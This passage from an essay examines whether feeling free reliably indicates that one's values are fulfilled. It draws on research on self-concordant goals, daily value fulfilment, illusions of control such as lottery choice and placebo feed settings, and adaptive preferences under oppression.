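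Other researchers have since found much the same chain. *Goal Striving, Coping, and Well-Being* (2011) studied 97 British athletes. Those who began the season with more autonomous motives were putting in more effort by mid-season, and that effort was associated with goal attainment, need satisfaction and well-being.

The largest synthesis is by Sezer, Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Motives, Approach/Avoidance Appraisals, Psychological Needs, and Well-Being*. They drew 978 effect sizes from 77 publications, and tested the original model with data from 10,289 people and an extended version with data from 39,470. In the original model, self-concordance was associated with effort and commitment, effort and commitment with progress, progress with satisfied needs, and satisfied needs with well-being. Each of these relationships was above 0.40, which is very large by the benchmarks they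 used, but the indirect effect of self-concordance on well-being through all of these steps was only 0.09.

They also looked at autonomous and controlled motives separately. Autonomous motives went with more progress, whereas controlled motives (external pressure and guilt) were not correlated with progress. So having good reasons for a goal seems to help people reach it more than not having bad ones.

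The results behind these averages varied so much between studies that, for most of the relationships, the range of effects Sezer and colleagues expect in a new study includes zero or an effect in the opposite direction. They also combined autonomy with competence and relatedness, so their figure for satisfied needs doesn't isolate felt freedom. Someone who felt very capable and well loved, but not very free, could still score highly.

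### Does success satisfy more when the goal fits?

For the conjecture, the most important part of the model is the claim that reaching a goal satisfies people more when the goal fits their values. In a regression, this claim is about the last term of

$$N = b_0 + b_1 C + b_2 A + b_3 (C \times A)$$

where $N$ is how well the person's needs are satisfied, $C$ is self-concordance and $A$ is attainment. If $b_3$ is positive, success brings more satisfaction to people whose goals fit them. If it is zero, success brings everyone about the same.

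Sezer and colleagues found only five studies that tested this, too few to pool. Sheldon and Elliot reported an effect of 0.21 for need satisfaction in one of their samples and 0.11 for well-being in another. A later study found an effect of 0.19, but its model fitted the data better without that effect included. Another study found no effect, and an unpublished one found an effect of −0.19, in the opposite direction to the prediction.

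If $b_3$ really is close to zero, that is a problem for Glisic, because people's sense of autonomy and competence would rise about as much when they reached a goal their parents had picked as when they reached one they cared about. Self-concordance could still matter through $b_1$, but that effect is present before anyone has achieved anything.

Feeling that a goal is one's own also doesn't make it achievable. Sheldon notes that failing at a self-concordant goal can leave people worse off than before. Sezer and colleagues add that people with autonomous motives are less likely to let go of a goal they cannot reach, though they are also readier to take up a new one. Jane, the untalented novelist in Tiberius's example, would probably score very high on self-concordance, because she loves writing and believes in it, and that may be why she keeps writing.

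### Asking people whether they live by their values

The studies of goals measure value fulfilment only indirectly. Oppenheim-Weller, Roccas and Kurman (2018) measured it directly by asking people how far they felt they were fulfilling each of the ten types of value identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include achievement, security and benevolence. Across nine samples, people who reported fulfilling any of the ten also reported higher well-being. How *important* people find their values, by contrast, has only a weak and inconsistent relationship with well-being.

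Hanel, Tunç and colleagues (2023), in *Value fulfillment and well-being*, examined whether value fulfilment or well-being comes first by testing whether each predicted the other the next day. On nine days, 184 people from Europe, India and Türkiye filled in a short diary between 8 and 10 pm. They rated from 0 to 10 how far they had acted in line with five types of value that day: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and conformity. They also rated their mood, satisfaction, motivation, sleep, stress, anxiety and depression.

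Self-direction was the best predictor of positive well-being the next day, which was about 0.11 points higher for each extra point of self-direction. The figure was 0.05 or 0.06 for hedonism, conformity and achievement. Each extra point of positive well-being also went with 0.17 more points of achievement and 0.12 more of stimulation the next day. In an earlier diary study by Grégoire and colleagues, people who felt well lived more by their values the next day, but living by their values didn't make the next day better.

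Of these results, the one for self-direction is the closest to felt freedom, since self-direction covers independent thought and action, and Schwartz included freedom among its values. It supports the idea that freedom is good for people. But here freedom is one value among several, whereas Glisic is interested in a feeling that sums up all of them.

The diary data also allow a rough test of the weighted sum, which few studies have examined. If a feeling adds up fulfilled values according to their importance, then a good day for achievement should affect that feeling more in someone who cares a lot about achievement. Hanel and colleagues expected this pattern too. They tested it for all five values and for both positive and negative well-being, but none of the ten results was significant. These results don't refute the weighted sum, because 184 people is a small sample for detecting such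 differences and the study measured well-being, not felt freedom.

The diary question measures only whether people *feel they acted* in accordance with a value. Jane could truthfully answer 10 for achievement after a long day working on an unreadable chapter. The question is therefore a better measure of freedom, as Glisic defines it, than of value fulfilment.

### How much of the correlation is built in

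None of these studies compares how free people feel with an independent record of how well their values are fulfilled. They mostly link autonomy to well-being, or value fulfilment to well-being. It is tempting to conclude that autonomy and value fulfilment must therefore go together, but this doesn't follow. If two quantities correlate with a third at $a$ and $b$, the correlation between them can lie anywhere in the range

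$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Sezer and colleagues report a correlation of roughly 0.40 between the three needs together and well-being. When planning their sample, Hanel and colleagues drew a correlation of 0.34 between value fulfilment and well-being from the 2018 work. If autonomy alone also correlates with well-being at 0.40, its correlation with value fulfilment could be anything from −0.73 to almost 1. A strongly negative correlation is very unlikely, but it is consistent with these two figures.

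When researchers do measure autonomy and values together, some of the correlation comes from how the two are defined. One item on the exercise questionnaire reads "Because I have a strong value for being active and healthy". Anyone who agrees with it gets a higher autonomy score, and will also tend to agree that they live by their values, because the two questions are nearly the same. This overlap is partly a flaw, but it also means that a measure of autonomy contains information about values, as Glisic needs it to. However, that information is about why people act, and doesn't show whether their actions succeed.

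Both sides of the comparison also usually come from the same person, often on the same day. In Sheldon and Elliot's larger sample, students rated even their own success, answering "How well are you doing?" for each goal, according to the World Database of Happiness. Someone in a good mood may give higher ratings for freedom, progress and happiness. Sezer and colleagues accept that shared methods explain part of the strong relationship between effort and progress, which was also weaker in the better studies.

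In the first study of *The association of autonomy support on memory need satisfaction and goal progress* (Chua, Philippe and Bouizegarene, 2021), students in Malaysia described a memory connected with a personal goal and rated how well it had satisfied their needs, with items such as "I felt free to do things and think how I wanted". They did so again three months later, when they also rated their progress. Progress correlated more strongly with the later memory ratings than with the earlier ones (0.51 against 0.28 among men, and 0.31 against 0.18 among women). Some decline over three months would be natural because people's situations change, but a passing mood on the day of the second questionnaire would produce the same pattern. Contrary to the model, self-concordance at the start had almost no correlation with later progress (0.03 for men and 0.04 for women).

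EJP Blog's *Happiness may shape what we value* (2025) describes a study that followed students through a period of change in their lives. The importance they gave to their values predicted their later well-being in only one case, among students in Hong Kong who cared about personal success. The post suggests that happiness may instead shape values. If so, a good mood could alter the weights $w_i$ in Glisic's sum as well as the ratings of how well each value is fulfilled.

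Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) reply that self-determination theory doesn't depend on single studies, because it is supported by a range of methods, including experiments, repeated questions during everyday life, and controlled interventions. Chua and colleagues cite earlier work in which outside readers rated how well the events in people's memories had satisfied those people's needs. The readers' ratings correlated at 0.70 with people's own, so people's answers reflect more than a private mood, although the readers had only the person's own account to go on.

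The most useful evidence for the conjecture comes from experiments Sheldon describes, in which researchers measured people's personalities and then randomly assigned them goals. Those whose goals didn't suit them reported lower self-concordance. Because the assignment was random, neither a cheerful temperament nor earlier success can explain the difference. Sheldon concludes that people who don't know what they want can usually still tell how they feel about the goals they *think* they want. This is close to Glisic's hope that a feeling can carry information about values people have never put into words.

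However, the experiments show that the feeling responds to whether a goal suits a person, not to whether they reach it. The experiments also deal with one thing at a time, as Glisic's examples do.

### How an outside demand becomes one's own

Many values start out as somebody else's demands. A pupil may do her homework at first to avoid getting into trouble, and a few years later because she wants to understand the subject. Deci and Ryan call this process internalisation. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) consider getting pupils to value education a central task of schools. If a school succeeds, the pupil feels more autonomous even though she is doing the same homework.

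Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, argue that people are naturally inclined to internalise dull but important activities, and that this can happen in two ways. In introjection, people take in the demand but still feel pressured by it, whereas in integration it becomes part of what they stand for.

The tennis player Andre Agassi, whom Sezer and colleagues quote, describes an experience of introjection. His father pushed him into the sport when he was a small child and demanded perfection. Agassi writes that his father's voice became his own: "I no longer need my father to torture me." When he became the best player in the world in 1995, he felt empty.

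Deci and colleagues gave people a boring task in the laboratory. They varied whether the experimenter gave a meaningful reason for doing it and acknowledged that people might not enjoy it, and whether the wording conveyed choice or pressure. Afterwards, they observed whether people carried on with the task when they no longer had to.

All three ingredients promoted internalisation and affected which kind occurred. When the situation was supportive, people who carried on longer tended to feel they had a choice and to find the task useful, which suggests integration. When it wasn't, people who carried on longer tended to feel *less* free, which suggests introjection. Behaviour alone would not have shown whether people had accepted the task, but their sense of freedom helped to show it. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) reviews further laboratory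 and field studies in which settings that met people's needs helped them to internalise what they had to learn.

This is good evidence that felt freedom distinguishes acceptance from inner pressure. It also shows how to produce that feeling. The three ingredients made the task no less dull, and the experimenters were the ones who wanted people to do it.

Suppose Marta is a nurse whose manager wants her to work on Thursdays, when her choir rehearses. He explains that the ward has too few experienced nurses on those evenings, says he knows how much she will miss singing, and asks whether she would be willing to help. Marta cares about her patients, and she agrees. If the shortage is real and she could have refused, the manager has helped her see how the shift serves something she values, and she gives up the choir for a reason she would still accept if she knew everything he knows.

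Suppose there is no shortage, and the manager says the same words because the rota is easier for him this way. Marta believes him, so she probably feels just as autonomous, but the patients gain nothing and she has lost her choir. Or suppose the shortage is real, but he would have put her on the shift whatever she said. Then his question only gave her the impression of having an option. Similarly, a fundraiser's reminder that you are free to refuse adds no option, but it can make you more likely to pay.

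Sympathy is harder to judge. A manager may acknowledge Marta's disappointment because he is considerate, or because he learned in training that doing so reduces complaints. His sympathy is part of taking her values into account if he would change the rota when her disappointment turned out to be serious. If nothing she said could change the rota, his sympathy only makes the shift easier to accept.

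Self-determination theorists can answer that they don't count deception as supporting autonomy. Chua and colleagues describe such support as offering real choice wherever possible, being responsive to the other person, and giving reasons for requests. The theorists could add that a demand which conflicts with someone's other values should be hard to integrate, so the pressure would eventually show. That may well be true of a demand the person understands, but Marta has integrated a reason that does fit her values and happens to be false. Her feeling of autonomy can't reflect that until somebody shows her the staffing figures.

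## Feeling in control without having control

People can be wrong about how much difference their actions make. This matters for measures of felt freedom because the World Values Survey covers "freedom of choice and control" in a single question. Psychologists can measure the error in a laboratory, where they decide how much control a person has and compare it with how much the person believes they have.

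### How much control a person has

Suppose you are sitting in front of a light and a button. In each round you press the button or leave it alone, and then the light comes on or stays off. Your actual control over the light is the probability that it comes on if you press, minus the probability that it comes on if you don't:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{light} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{light} \mid \text{no press})$$

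If the light comes on 75% of the time when you press and 25% when you don't, $\Delta P$ is 0.5. If it comes on 75% of the time either way, $\Delta P$ is zero, because pressing makes no difference to how often you see the light. If it comes on 30% of the time when you press and never otherwise, you have some control over it, even though it stays dark in most rounds.

To find out whether the button affects the light, you have to leave it alone fairly often, and people who want the light on tend not to. If you press in 36 of 40 rounds, only four rounds can show you what happens when you don't. Suppose the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not you press. There is a 26% chance that it comes on in at most two of those four rounds, which makes pressing look useful. There is a 32% chance that it comes on in all four, which makes pressing look harmful. Because this comparison is unreliable,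 people may be tempted to go by how often things turn out well instead.

Marta's faulty scheduling app puts her in this position. If she happens to get most of the evenings she asks for, she will naturally think the app works, because she never tries a month without ranking evenings.

### The light experiments

In 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published four experiments in which students tried to work out how much control they had over a light. The researchers varied the students' actual control and how often the light came on, and sometimes put money at stake. Mildly depressed students were surprisingly accurate. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had control when they had none, especially if the light came on frequently or they wanted it to. Psychologists came to call this difference "depressive realism".

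The part about depression hasn't held up well. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated one of the experiments online, starting with 248 people. According to Tech Explorist, participants played 40 rounds with a light they partly controlled, or with one that came on a quarter or three quarters of the time whatever they did. The original pattern did not reappear. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the team had repeated only the second of the four experiments, which had the least robust findings. But Cobbs also found that people with clinical depression were no more accurate than others.

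The effect of frequent success has held up better. Everyone in Cobbs's study seemed to judge their control by how often they succeeded. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* (2020), Studer, Geniole and colleagues gave people two buttons that had no effect on a light. In their second experiment, the light came on in 75% of rounds for one group and 25% for the other. The 75% group rated its control roughly 30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

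### Choosing a lottery ticket

Langer (1975) introduced the term "illusion of control" in *The Illusion of Control*, defining it as expecting a higher probability of personal success than the facts warrant. Langer thought people confuse chance with skill when a game of chance has features they know from games of skill: choice, familiarity, involvement and competition. In one study, people cut cards against a rival who seemed either confident or nervous, although the rival's manner could not affect the outcome.

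*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's two best-known lottery studies. In the first, office workers paid a dollar for a ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Some chose their ticket, while others were given one. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, the 27 choosers asked for $8.67 on average and the other 26 people for $1.96. In the second, Langer varied people's involvement by revealing the three numbers on their ticket either over several days or all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of those who had learned them all at once.

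A meta-analysis by Stefan and David (2013) found a moderate to large average effect of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75) for the factors thought to cause the illusion. But the studies measured such different things that Stefan and David suspected there was more than one phenomenon involved.

Later evidence on choice is mostly negative. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that Langer's choosers may have liked the player on their ticket, or feared the regret of selling a winner. They ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people, mostly with lotteries. In the first nine, people who chose their own number, colour or chocolate neither expected a better result nor bet more than people who got one at random.

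Their measures did detect real control. In the tenth experiment, people had 50 cents to bet on one of six numbers. When some numbers had better odds than others, people who could choose their number bet an average of 25 cents, and the others bet 20. When all six had the same odds, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

Choosing seemed to matter only when people had to estimate the chance that one of several identical boxes contained a prize. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 36% chance on average, and the others 32%. Most people correctly rated their box no better than chance. The minority who rated it higher had thought one box was luckier before they chose. Someone who thinks the middle box is luckier will take it if allowed to, and will then rate their own box higher than someone who got a box at random.

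Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. Of the people who had chosen a box, 22.0% gave the boxes unequal chances, compared with 22.2% of those who had received one at random and 20.7% of those who didn't have one yet. Superstition and gambling problems predicted these beliefs, but choosing did not. Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *Click'n'Roll*, also found no illusion of control when people had money at stake.

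Clark and Wohl think the case against Langer may be partly a straw man. In real lotteries people pick their children's birthdays, not one of three identical boxes, and Langer never thought choice was the only cause of feeling in control. We also learn little from the new experiments about involvement, familiarity or competition.

The evidence on felt freedom has a bigger gap, because Klusowski and colleagues asked people how likely they were to win, not how free they felt. Vernhout and colleagues did ask about freedom and control, and found that who made the decision had a large effect on the answers. A person can enjoy picking a ticket while knowing that the odds are the same. An empty choice may therefore raise felt freedom without creating a false belief, in which case explaining the odds wouldn't reduce the feeling.

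### What a designer can add

A designer can supply all of the cues without giving people any control. Clark and Wohl give examples from slot machines. Some machines add involvement with a button for stopping the reels. The machine has already settled the result when the reels start to spin, but many gamblers still feel that they caused a win by pressing the button. Other machines combine choice with frequent success by letting players choose how many lines to bet on. More lines bring small wins more often but leave the overall rate of return unchanged. A designer can also invent a weak opponent, advertise the prize to make players want it more, or let players use familiar numbers.

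Frequent success is sometimes an informative cue, however. If the light stands for something a person values, such as a child's good health, then seeing it frequently means that the value is being fulfilled, whoever or whatever is responsible. The person is wrong to feel in control, but the feeling still contains information about value fulfilment, which is what Glisic wants to measure. A slot machine player's feeling of control contains very little of this information, because the player sees many small wins but loses money overall.

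### Settings that do nothing

Such errors are likely with social media control settings because users can rarely check what the settings do. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) compared feeds with and without controls in an interview study and an online study. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random. This makes the illusion hard to correct, because people who blame themselves for a failure don't see it as evidence that the control doesn't work.

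Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, ran a larger test in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for one minute. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a slider that looked the same but showed a random part of the feed, and some had a button that only swapped the first two threads.

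The effect on satisfaction almost disappeared. The largest difference between any two groups was 0.13 points on a 7-point scale, compared with about one point in 2018. One possible reason is that people in the earlier study saw only ten posts at a time. Even a random slider let them see more posts, so it gave them some real control, though not the kind its label described.

Only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Using the random slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, multiplying the odds by an estimated 1.5. Using the working slider multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.3, and the ranges of uncertainty for the two estimates overlap almost completely. The feeling of control was weak in both groups and did not indicate which people could really filter their feed.

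### People with a lot of control underestimate it

In experiments where nobody has any control, every error has to be an overestimate, because nobody can report less than no control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, therefore also tested people who had a lot of control. Collins, in *The illusion of the illusion of control*, describes the task, in which people clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and were accurate only when it worked every time.

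The data warrant some caution because Gino has faced accusations, which she denies, of manipulating data in other papers, and Many Co-Authors' *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control* records that she handled all the data files for this one. But Moore reports there that a preregistered replication of the second study gave largely the same results. Cobbs independently found the same pattern, with people overestimating low control and underestimating high control.

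Gino and colleagues suggest that people are simply imprecise about how much control they have. When they aren't sure, they give answers closer to the middle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's judged control $J$ depends on actual control $C$, both on a scale from 0 to 100, like this:

$$J = 20 + 0.6\,C$$

Someone with no control then gives an answer of 20, and someone with 85 points of control gives an answer of 71. If a person's control falls from 85 to 15, their answer falls by only 42 points instead of 70. (The line fails at the very top, where people in the experiment were accurate, probably because a click that always works is easy to recognise.)

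So felt control can mislead at both ends and still carry information. In this example, people with more control always give higher answers, and anyone who knew the formula could calculate the true values from the answers. But differences between people would be harder to detect because random errors in their answers would be larger relative to those differences.

Frequent success does more damage, because it can reverse the order. Let $R$ be the percentage of rounds in which the light comes on, and suppose that

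$$J = 10 + 0.5\,C + 0.3\,R$$

Anna's light comes on 75% of the time whatever she does, so she has no control, but she rates her control at 32.5. Ben's light comes on 25% of the time when he presses and 5% when he doesn't, which gives him 20 points of control. If he presses in half of the rounds, he sees the light in only 15% of them and rates his control at 24.5. Anna therefore feels more in control than Ben, even though she has no control and he has some. Their ratings would be much more useful for judging their actual control to someone who also knew how often each light came on.

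### Illusions that help people

Some psychologists defend mild illusions of control because they help people persist. Studer and colleagues tested this by paying people whenever the light came on, gradually reducing the payment from ten cents to one. During this phase, the light came on half the time for everyone, and people could stop whenever they liked. Those who had previously seen it come on 70% of the time continued for 169 rounds on average, compared with 159 for the 50% group and 148 for the 30% group. Differences in felt control accounted for most of this effect.

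In the second experiment, persisting was a bad idea, because people paid two cents a round to compete against an invented opponent who won more and more often. Those who had frequently seen the light come on beforehand stayed in the competition longer. They also tended to leave with less money, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Here, however, people's ratings of their own control didn't explain why they stayed.

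Feeling in control can also be valuable in itself. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which people with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause severe anxiety. Those who had a dial that supposedly reduced the gas had fewer symptoms, though the dial did nothing. Gossner and Steiner show mathematically that, for someone who can't take in all the information, an illusion of control can be part of the best way to perceive the world under certain conditions.

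An illusion of control that is good for someone is still inaccurate, but it can bring about some of the success they wrongly believed they could already count on. Studer and colleagues have in mind stroke patients, who often do far less exercise than prescribed. A patient who overestimates how much each session helps may train more and recover better. If she rated her control in March, the rating would be too high, but it could still be a good forecast of how well she will walk in June. A gambler who gave the same rating may also keep going for longer, but will probably have less money in June. Someone who saw only the two ratings couldn't tell which person the illusion was likely to help.

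## When desires shrink to fit the options

People can feel free because they overestimate their control, a factual mistake that somebody could in principle correct. They can also feel free without any such mistake, because they no longer want what they can't have. On Glisic's account, losing a desire removes a felt restriction as completely as lifting a ban does. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for desires that have shrunk or shifted because the thing once wanted was out of reach.

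### The fox and the grapes

The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. His *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, starts from the fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster uses the fable to criticize the utilitarian idea that a society should judge its arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

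Elster contrasts this with deliberate character planning, in which someone sees that a wish is hopeless and sets out to care about something else. Suppose Marta's manager refuses to give her Thursdays off. She might decide to put her energy into a Sunday choir instead. Or she might find after a few months that singing never meant much to her, and ignore the Sunday choir too, although she could easily join it. She would stop feeling restricted either way, but she would still sing only in the first case. Elster thinks unnoticed adaptation tends to overshoot, as in the second case, while planning can fit a person's wants exactly to what is possible.

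Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never explains what separates the two. The problem can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because people don't deliberately make themselves hungry or sleepy either, and those desires are harmless. Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, which explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film so that people want some in the interval. Once they learn why, they either find reasons of their own for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox can believe he rejects the grapes because they are sour only while he overlooks the height of the trellis.

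### Contentment under oppression

Isaiah Berlin used the phrase "doctrine of sour grapes" against theories that locate freedom inside the person. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018) summarise the objection in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*. If people are free whenever they act in line with their guiding values, a prisoner in an isolation cell can be free, and anyone can become completely free by lowering their aspirations far enough. A contented slave would count as freer than a rebellious one with the same master.

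Glisic's definition of freedom as being able to exercise one's values is open to this objection, because someone with very modest values can exercise them almost anywhere. Glisic could reply that the conjecture is about what feeling free reveals, and that a contented slave's values may really be fulfilled. We would then have to ask whether we should judge the slave's life by those values.

Elster's remedy is to count a want towards a person's freedom only if the person is also free not to act on it. A slave who wants to obey gains no freedom from obeying, since he isn't free to disobey. Elster also treats wants a person isn't free to satisfy as a sign of autonomy, because they show that circumstances haven't shaped all of the person's desires. If he is right, a low rating of felt freedom can be a sign that someone's desires are still their own.

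The best-known real cases come from India. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* reports a health survey that the economist Amartya Sen often cites. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked people to rate their own health. 45.6% of widowers called it "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, even though widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concludes that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction than their situation warrants, and that anyone who bases a calculation on satisfaction then mistakes this distortion for the truth.

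Unlike the fox, who wanted the grapes and gave them up, many of the women in Sen's cases had never known anything else. Nussbaum met Jayamma, a labourer in a brick kiln, who did heavier work than the men for less pay and without any chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she took this to be how things were and would remain. Gram and colleagues mention an ethnography of a South Indian fishing village where women often regarded domestic violence as a "force of nature" that broke out when men lost their temper. Glisic doesn't feel less free for being unable to levitate, because nobody can. A woman who sees her husband's violence as equally unavoidable may likewise not feel that it makes her less free.

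Learning can then make people feel worse even as their lives improve. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum spoke to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they protected their food from flies, washed more often and protested to the local government for clean water and electricity. They were much more discontented although their lives had improved a little, so judging the programme by their satisfaction would have made it look like a failure.

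### Which weights should count

A weighted sum can hide a loss. Take again the person whose family, work and music have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fulfilment levels of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.48. Suppose that family life gets worse, so that its fulfilment falls to 0.2, and that the person comes to care less about it. The weights shift to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The new score is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.49$$

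Nothing in this person's life has improved, yet the score is slightly higher. By the old weights, it would have fallen to 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.38. In general, the change in the score splits into two parts:

$$F' - F = \sum_i w_i\,(v_i' - v_i) + \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,v_i'$$

The change in the score has two parts. The first is the change in the person's life, measured by what they used to care about, which is −0.10 here. The second comes from caring about different things, and is +0.11. Someone who sees only the scores sees the total, a gain of 0.01, and can't tell that the person's life got worse by their earlier values.

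In this example we don't have to choose between the old weights and the new ones, because the fall in family life is a loss by both. With the new weights, the earlier life scores 0.53 and the later one 0.49. The apparent gain comes only from scoring the earlier life with the old weights and the later life with the new ones.

The choice becomes unavoidable when one value is fulfilled more and another less. Suppose family life falls to 0.2 as before, but work rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The person's life has got worse by the old weights (from 0.48 to 0.44) but better by the new ones (from 0.53 to 0.59).

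Neither set of weights is always right. If the old weights always counted, we would have to count it as a loss when an adult outgrows a childhood hobby. If the new ones always counted, anyone able to change what people care about, including an AI system, could turn losses into gains. It seems to matter why the weights changed. A woman who discovers in her forties that research absorbs her more than she had imagined has learned something about her values. A man who throws himself into work because his children no longer answer his calls may still judge his life by his relationship with them, whatever he says. Glisic expects errors to disappear as people discover and revise their values, but people can also revise their values out of resignation, and the score is calculated the same way in both cases.

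### When people resist a restriction and when they rationalise it

Psychologists have long found that people sometimes react against a restriction and want the forbidden thing more, but sometimes decide that the restriction is reasonable and the forbidden thing not worth much. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction looks final.

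In their first study, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students told the law was certain favoured lower limits more than the first group did, and students told it was probable favoured them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often (standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40).

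The second study tested whether the students had simply inferred that a law nobody opposes is a good law. In it, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The certainty of the ban affected their attitudes only when it concerned their own country, whereas an inference about the law's quality should have had the same effect for both countries. People facing a ban that was certain cared less about using a phone while driving, while those facing a ban that was only likely cared more, even if its chance of failing was small.

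The samples were small, with about 25 people per group in the first study and 32 in the second. In the first study, the overall effect of the uncertain law narrowly missed statistical significance. People also gave their opinions minutes after reading about a moderate rule. Laurin and colleagues doubt that anyone would rationalise an announcement that the state will arrange all marriages.

A follow-up by Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), *Response to restrictive policies*, suggests that attention matters as well. People responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but their minds were busy.

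The results don't fit easily with an experiment on felt freedom. Lau and Wenzel's participants felt less free after losing an option, even though the loss was final. Perhaps people devalue a lost option without regaining the freedom they felt before, or perhaps the feeling recovers only later. Laurin and colleagues asked about support, annoyance and importance, so their studies show that desires can change quickly, but not how much felt freedom changes with them.

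If felt freedom does follow desire, a likely ban will lower it more than a certain one, even though the certain ban takes away more. Hope of change would also lower it. Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens rationalise a regime as long as it seems permanent, and may turn against it when they see similar regimes fall. Their sense of freedom could then collapse even though the government had imposed no new restrictions.

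### Reading a contented country

The polling company Gallup asks people in many countries whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. We can compare their answers with expert ratings of political rights. Suppose 90% of people are satisfied in a dictatorship and 70% in a democracy. People in the dictatorship may have adapted their desires to the options they have, but at least three other explanations would fit the same figures.

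People who can't vote their government out may say they are satisfied with their freedom because they are afraid to complain to an interviewer. If so, more of them should express dissatisfaction when they are sure that nobody can trace their answers. They may belong to a culture in which people give agreeable answers to most questions, in which case they should sound just as satisfied with the roads and the schools. Or they may take the question to be about jobs, marriage and where to live. If they can choose all of these, they may be answering accurately the question as they understand it. But if they have adapted their desires to their options, their satisfaction should fall when they learn how others live, even if their own situation stays the same.

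The Indian cases are open to similar doubts. A widow might have compared herself with other widows, or thought it improper to complain. Nussbaum adds that widowers used to being looked after may have felt unusually sorry for themselves. Still, it is hard to believe that only one in forty of these widows was in poor health. In Andhra Pradesh, the women may have learned from the programme which answers visitors hoped for, but that wouldn't explain why they went to the local government to demand clean water.

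Combining the survey with the political ratings doesn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, a country that scores 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.1 for rights has the same average as one that scores 0.5 for both. Gram and colleagues argue that measures of inner and outer freedom rest on contradictory assumptions, so researchers should choose one as their main measure and use the other as a check. They cite the psychologist Stephanie Riger's complaint that inner measures promote the "*sense of* empowerment" over actual power.

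### In defence of adapted desires

Much adaptation is harmless, and some of it is wise. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. Most people with such dreams adjust them to what they can achieve, usually without planning to, and are better off for it. She therefore rejects Elster's general suspicion of desires that people adjust to reality. Jayamma's case troubles her because Jayamma stopped expecting, or never learned to expect, equal pay, which people have a right to, unlike operatic fame.

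Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's development programmes, also defines adaptive preferences by their content. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she means preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they might be persuaded to change under better conditions and after scrutiny. She doesn't think such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious.

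Khader warns that outsiders see adaptive preferences where there are none. They may assume that a person wants what she chose, when she is making the best of a bad situation. They may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. They may also overlook that someone had to give up one good to keep another. For example, a woman may risk HIV, though she doesn't want to, because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused unprotected sex. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* considers a mother who marries off a daughter she cannot feed, because the girl needs a husband with money to survive, and argues that such forced trade-offs aren't adaptive preferences.

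Felt freedom could be more useful than behaviour here. The mother's actions look the same whether she approves of early marriage or hates it, but if she hates it, she will probably say she had no choice. Felt freedom can help expose a forced trade-off, as long as the person still wants what they gave up.

Khader also argues that oppressed people usually lose their sense of what is good for them only in some areas of life. Jayamma, for example, accepted unequal pay but strongly defended her bodily integrity. An overall rating of felt freedom can't show such differences, but separate questions about work, marriage and safety might.

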